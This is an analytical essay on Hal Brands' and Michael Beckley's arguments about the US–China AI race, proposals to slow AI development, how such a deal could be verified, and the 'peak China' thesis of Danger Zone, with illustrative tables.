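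The evidence so far is mixed. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, as Leonard would expect, but they have not caught up. In Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the question as open. They point out that people who prioritize frontier AI assume breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. They prefer a strategy that works in either case.

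Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who wrote the book's chapter on first-mover advantage, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state's success with a military innovation depends on whether it can pay for it and reorganise its forces around it. By that standard, a six-month lead in models may be worth little militarily. Brands thinks the United States would need three or four years to build enough drones, and in that time a rival could catch up several times over. The Pentagon would have to adopt AI much faster to turn the lead into deterrence, and Brands is least sure that the United States will do this well.

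Ahmed and Chorev (2026) raise a similar problem in the opening chapter of *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that leading powers will struggle to turn an AI advantage into dominance because they still depend on foreign resources and partners and have trouble adopting the technology at home. Brands could accept the point about partners, since he has long argued that America needs its allies to match China.

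### The September 2026 debate on slowing down

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown in AI development, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Fears of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Leicht and Singer (2026) emphasise one reason for slowing down in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, which is that governments and most other institutions cannot keep up.

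Brands responded on 16 September with *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*. According to AEI's summary, he argues that if the United States is thinking about "pausing or pacing the AI frontier", it must also get serious about ensuring that China restrains itself. This fits with his comment to Pethokoukis a year earlier that others would move ahead even if America did not, but he now allows for a slowdown if others hold back too.

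A hypothetical example shows why the condition matters to him. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of normal progress.

| China's pace during that year | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 months | None |
| Three-quarters speed | 9 months | 3 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 6 months |

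The top row is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. The example also leaves out that companies and armed forces could keep adopting existing models during a slowdown, and the Pentagon might even benefit from the extra time.

The bottom row is the outcome Brands wants, but China has little reason to agree to it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual agreement. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi telling Trump more bluntly that if he is worried his AI is spinning out of control, he should do something about it. Brands therefore needs either a credible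 threat or an offer that China wants, and an offer generous enough to win Beijing over might give up some of the US advantage he is trying to protect.

His position lies between two camps that Singer (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*. One believes that talks will get nowhere unless China is desperate. The other wants full international treaties, which Singer thinks is asking for too much because the two governments do not yet agree on the worst risks. He favours cooperation that does not depend on trust. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss.

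Brands is closer to the sceptics on China's intentions and closer to the treaty camp on the possibility of slowing down. If the United States took precautions only when China did too, Beijing would have a veto over American caution. But if an American company built a model that it could not control, or one that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, Americans would be in danger whatever China did. Some precautions are therefore worth taking alone, and the case for reciprocity is much stronger for the overall pace of development than for safeguards on a particular model.

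### What verification would require

In the example above, if China promised half speed but secretly continued at full speed, the United States would lose half a month of its lead every month. If inspectors took six months to discover this, the United States would have lost half its lead by then. A deal would therefore need fairly quick detection and penalties that both sides found credible.

The two governments would first have to agree on what to limit. They could cap the computing power used for training, but Chinese labs have become good at getting more out of fewer chips, so equal caps would not guarantee equal progress. Inspectors would also need to count each country's advanced chips, including smuggled ones and those its companies rent abroad. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could at least count each other's missile silos by satellite, but a data centre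 that is training a new model can look much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions. Finding out what the chips were doing would probably require access to company records or to the machines themselves, which neither country's armed forces would welcome.

A narrower deal might be easier. In October 2026 Schmidt, a co-author of MAIM, joined the historian Niall Ferguson and the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen in suggesting limits on models that are too capable at tasks such as cyberattacks and biological design, along with thresholds for release. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they thought this could ease the rivalry but would be hard to supervise. Outsiders can test a model once a company has released it, but would find it much harder to know what unreleased models a laboratory or an army had.

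## How does the AI writing relate to his book Danger Zone?

*Danger Zone: The Coming Conflict with China* (2022) and the AI columns recommend many of the same policies but describe China rather differently. Brands and Michael Beckley present China in the book as running out of time, while Brands warns in the columns that it could overtake the United States by putting AI to use faster.

### The argument of the book

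*China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (Brands and Beckley, 2021), published in *Foreign Policy*, was an early version of the argument in *Danger Zone*. Brands and Beckley were disputing the Thucydides Trap, a term used by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Allison holds that war almost always results when one great power threatens to displace another, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of *Danger Zone*. Brands and Beckley thought instead that China's relative power was peaking and would soon start to fade.

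*Danger Zone* argues that a rising state whose growth is slowing is more dangerous than one that expects to keep rising. Years of fast growth have given it a strong military and large ambitions, and alarmed its rivals. Once growth slows, its leaders can see that their position will get worse. If they want something they can only take by force, they may decide to take it while they still can. The book's best-known examples are Germany in 1914, whose generals feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, and Japan in 1941, which attacked after the United States cut off its oil.

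A review in The Strategist notes that Danger Zone describes China as rising and declining at once. Its military is still growing while its economy and population have turned down, so its navy's rapid growth doesn't contradict the book's thesis. In a passage that China Leadership Monitor quotes, Brands and Beckley estimate that China's working-age population will shrink by about 70 million from 2020 to 2035, while the number of older people grows by 130 million.

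Beckley gives more of the economic evidence in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a paper for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. He points out that China's official growth rate fell from 15 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019, and that many economists put the true rate at about half that. He also calculates that productivity had been falling by about one percentage point a year, so essentially all of China's growth came from spending and borrowing more.

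The risk of war is therefore highest in the 2020s. Beckley told Tufts Now (2022) that China had a window to attack Taiwan this decade because the American and Taiwanese militaries, though powerful, had not adapted to China's strategy.

### Advice for a sprint

Beckley wants Washington to treat the rivalry as a "decade-long sprint" and to concentrate on two dangers, a Chinese conquest of Taiwan and Chinese control of economic chokepoints. Chokepoints are goods and services that other countries cannot do without, such as computer chips, telecommunications networks, medical supplies and rare earth minerals.

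He recommends deploying missile launchers and armed drones near Taiwan immediately, even if that takes money from more advanced weapons. For the chokepoints, he wants coalitions of allies to develop alternatives to Chinese products and enforce export and investment controls in a few critical industries. In other areas, he is happy for Beijing to waste money on loss-making projects abroad and on aircraft carriers that will not be ready for combat for decades (*The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley, 2023).

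Brands also sets limits on this pressure, arguing that Washington should not pursue regime change, a full technological embargo or across-the-board trade sanctions. He worries that the United States could choke China's economy and provoke Beijing over Taiwan while failing to deter it militarily, which he calls "a recipe for disaster".

### Beckley's historical study

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, published in the journal *International Security*, Beckley (2023) asks why a rising power that profits from the existing order would risk its gains, and answers that slowing growth is one reason. He examined every case in the past 150 years in which a fast-growing great power went through a long slowdown. By his account, none of them mellowed, and most cracked down on dissent at home while expanding abroad.

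The Wilson Center paper gives a threshold for what counts. A country qualifies if its economy grew by at least 3.5 per cent a year for at least a decade and its average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Nearly a dozen great powers did. These are some of Beckley's examples:

| Slowdown | Expansion abroad, according to Beckley |
|---|---|
| United States, late nineteenth century | War with Spain; seizure of Puerto Rico, the Philippines and the Panama Canal route |
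| Russia, around 1900 | Occupation of parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops |
| Germany and Japan, between the world wars | Conquest of neighbours for resources and "living space" |
| France, 1970s | Troops in former African colonies and a dozen interventions over two decades |
| Japan, 1970s | Fivefold growth in foreign investment; patrols up to 1,000 miles from its coast |
| Russia, after 2009 | Pressure on neighbours to join its trade bloc; annexation of Crimea |

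Beckley thinks how violent the expansion will be depends largely on how open the world economy is and how closely the government is tied to big companies. Japan in the 1970s could still sell its goods abroad, so it expanded mostly through trade and investment. Five state-dominated economies faced closing markets, and all five turned to military coercion or conquest. He considers China a high risk because it is a state-capitalist dictatorship facing growing protectionism.

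The results are suggestive, but "expansion" is a very broad category if it covers both Japanese property purchases and Nazi conquest. The stronger finding about state-dominated economies rests on five cases, three of which are Imperial Russia, the Soviet Union and contemporary Russia, so it may partly reflect something about Russia. Germany before 1914, one of the book's best-known examples, is not among the slowdowns Beckley describes in either summary of his research. German leaders then worried less about a weak economy than about Russian rearmament, which fits the idea of a closing window but not the idea that slow growth closes it.

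Supporting Beckley's claim that peaking powers are the most dangerous kind also requires comparing them with powers that kept rising. Prussia, for example, fought three wars between 1864 and 1871, during an industrial boom and just before the 150 years Beckley covers.

### The "peak China" debate

Many critics accept that China has serious problems and still reject the conclusion. Medeiros's 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Delusion of Peak China*, opens with a list of Xi's troubles, including street protests, a slowing economy and departing investors. In *Has China's power peaked?*, written for GZERO Media after he debated Beckley, Ian Bremmer points out that analysts have announced China's peak for decades and have so far always been wrong. That is a reason for caution, though a forecast that failed in 1995 is weak evidence about a country whose workforce is now shrinking.

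A more damaging objection is that Beijing can bide its time over Taiwan, as *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* argues in Foreign Affairs. If so, the danger will last well beyond the 2020s, and a Pentagon that had followed Beckley's advice to sacrifice long-term weapons for immediate ones could later need the weapons it gave up. The Wire China's *Peak Confusion* (2024) likewise warns that misjudging China's economy and military potential could have serious consequences for American policy.

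Some of the demographic claims were too strong. Beckley seems to have been right that China's population would shrink but wrong about how fast. In the Wilson Center paper, he cited estimates that it could halve, perhaps within 30 years. In *China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power*, published in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the demographer Nicholas Eberstadt cites a UN projection that the population will fall by over 150 million, or about a tenth, by 2050. But births have dropped again since that projection. Eberstadt calculates that at the 2025 rate, every 100 Chinese women of childbearing age would have only 43 daughters and 18 granddaughters.

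The thesis also depends on what Chinese leaders believe, since a government that doesn't expect to decline has no reason to hurry. According to research in China Leadership Monitor, Chinese scholars and officials paid little attention to the "peak China" idea until *The Economist* put it on its cover in May 2023. An official campaign against the idea began in March 2024, and Xi himself criticised the idea. He may think it is false, or he may worry about its effect on investors and the public. Leaders who privately feared decline would probably deny it too.

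Beckley has not abandoned the book's argument. In a 2024 speech, *The End of China's Rise & the Future of Global Order*, he predicted that historians would remember the 2020s as the decade when China's rise ended. By April 2026 he was applying the idea of stagnation to the world's leading powers in general. He told Tufts Now (2026) that America's weakness lay in "translating its latent power advantages into mobilized hard assets".

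### Where the columns agree with the book

That remark is close to Brands' complaint that the United States invents AI well but may be slow to use it. The book and the columns also both treat time as short and technology as a main source of national power. Brands still thinks only a coalition can match China's scale, and his case for chip controls follows the book's advice to deny China a few critical inputs.

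The AI writing and the book differ most over Chinese technology. In 2022 Beckley listed China's weaknesses in advanced industries, including its reliance on imports for 80 per cent of its computer chips, and doubted that the country would soon become a high-productivity economy. Three years later Brands warned about Chinese robots, automated factories and popular open-weight models.

Brands could reasonably hold both views. A country can stay strong in one field while its economy weakens, as the Soviet Union did in missiles and space. An ageing country also has more reason to automate. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* describes AI and automation as part of Beijing's response to China's shrinking workforce, along with better pensions and subsidies for having children. Some of the Chinese strength that worries Brands may therefore result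 from the decline he and Beckley described.

The difference in timescale is harder to reconcile. Beckley's sprint favours weapons and partners that are available now, but countries take many years to spread AI through their factories, offices and armies. A government with a limited budget would have to choose how much to spend on each.

On 16 November 2026, AEI listed a new commentary by Brands, *How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone*. The title echoes the book's but may refer to a different danger. In the book, the danger comes from a China that may attack before its power fades. An "AI danger zone" could instead be a period when AI is powerful and safeguards are poor, which would fit the debate about slowing down that Brands had joined two months earlier. It could also be a period when competition over AI makes war more likely. The headline is too little evidence that Brands was applying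 the book's peaking-power thesis to AI, though "survive" does suggest a danger that eventually passes, as in the book.

### Could AI reverse China's decline?

Brands and Beckley have good reason to ask whether AI will let China produce more with fewer workers, because that would weaken one of the main supports of their thesis. Beckley's chapter "AI, Demographics, and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers" appears in the part of *Geopolitics of AI* (Brands, 2026) on the balance of power.

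The numbers in *Danger Zone* give a rough idea of how much help China needs from AI. China had about 970 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2020. Losing 70 million of them by 2035 would shrink the workforce by about 7 per cent, or half a per cent a year. To make up for that, output per worker would have to grow by an extra half a percentage point a year, which seems within reach if AI spreads widely. But on Beckley's figures, productivity had been falling by a percentage point a year, so China would have to reverse that trend as well.

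Replacing the workers would solve only part of the problem. Beckley cites demographers who expect that China will have to raise age-related spending from 10 to 30 per cent of GDP by 2050. AI could help to pay for that only if the state taxed the gains and spent them on the elderly. Beckley also put spare capacity in major Chinese industries at more than 30 per cent. Because robots don't buy goods, Chinese companies would need even more foreign customers if AI increased production further, at a time when other countries are raising trade barriers. In Beckley's theory, that is one of the conditions that make a peaking power aggressive.

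Finance is less likely to be the obstacle. *The Global Transition*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper modelling demographics, AI and economic power, projects that worldwide ageing will produce a glut of capital and very low returns on it. Financing automation should then be cheap, but the low returns also mean that each extra machine earns little.

AI will presumably raise American productivity too, so it could make China richer without improving its relative position. Beijing's expectations may matter more in the short run. If Xi believes AI will restore growth, he has a reason to wait, and China becomes a less urgent threat but a stronger long-term competitor. That would weaken the book's thesis and strengthen Brands' warning about Chinese adoption of AI.

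### Could a growing American lead provoke an attack?

The peaking-power argument creates a problem for Brands' view that American advantage keeps the peace. If a state is most dangerous when it expects to get weaker, a widening American lead in AI could tempt China to act sooner by making its future look worse. Brands doesn't raise this objection in the August 2025 column or in the interview with Pethokoukis; it is an inference from reading the book alongside his AI writing.

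Timing is the crux. Suppose Chinese planners estimate their chances of taking Taiwan by force. The figures here are invented.

| Situation | Chance if China attacks now | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the balance | 40% | 40% |
| China expects American AI weapons but the Pentagon has not built them | 40% | 10% |
| The Pentagon has already deployed them | 10% | 10% |

China has a reason to hurry only in the middle row of the table. An American lead in AI models would frighten Beijing before it gave the Pentagon better weapons, and Brands thinks the United States needs three or four years to build enough drones. During those years, China's incentive to attack might peak while the deterrent he proposes was at its weakest.

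Japan in 1941 is an uncomfortable precedent for export controls. The oil embargo gave Japanese leaders a deadline, because their navy would eventually run out of fuel. Chip controls are much less severe, since China makes chips of its own and a shortage would not immobilise its armed forces. Japan could hope to seize oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, whereas Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines and supplies, so they would probably be of little use to an invader. Still, the precedent supports Beckley's warning against a full technological embargo.

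*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage a leading AI project, without assuming that those rivals are in decline. A state that also expected its economy to weaken would have even less reason to wait.

Schneider's finding that fear leads to preemption less often than anger or overconfidence gives Brands some support, but it also counts against his own book, whose argument relies on fear driving leaders to war. The two situations differ, though, because preemption means striking an enemy who seems about to attack, while a peaking power fights to avoid being weaker years later.

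For now, the American lead doesn't seem to be widening. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best models had shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to about two or three, even as Washington tightened its chip controls. Senators cited a longer gap of six to nine months in November 2026, but neither estimate should make Beijing feel that it must act soon or lose for good.

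If the American AI lead started to grow, the book's advice would become more useful. Missiles and drones near Taiwan would lower China's chances immediately, so the Pentagon would not have to rely on weapons it had yet to build. Beckley also recommends combining deterrence with reassurance. A matched slowdown like the one Brands proposed in September might reassure China, which would have less to fear from a steady American lead than from one that grew every year.
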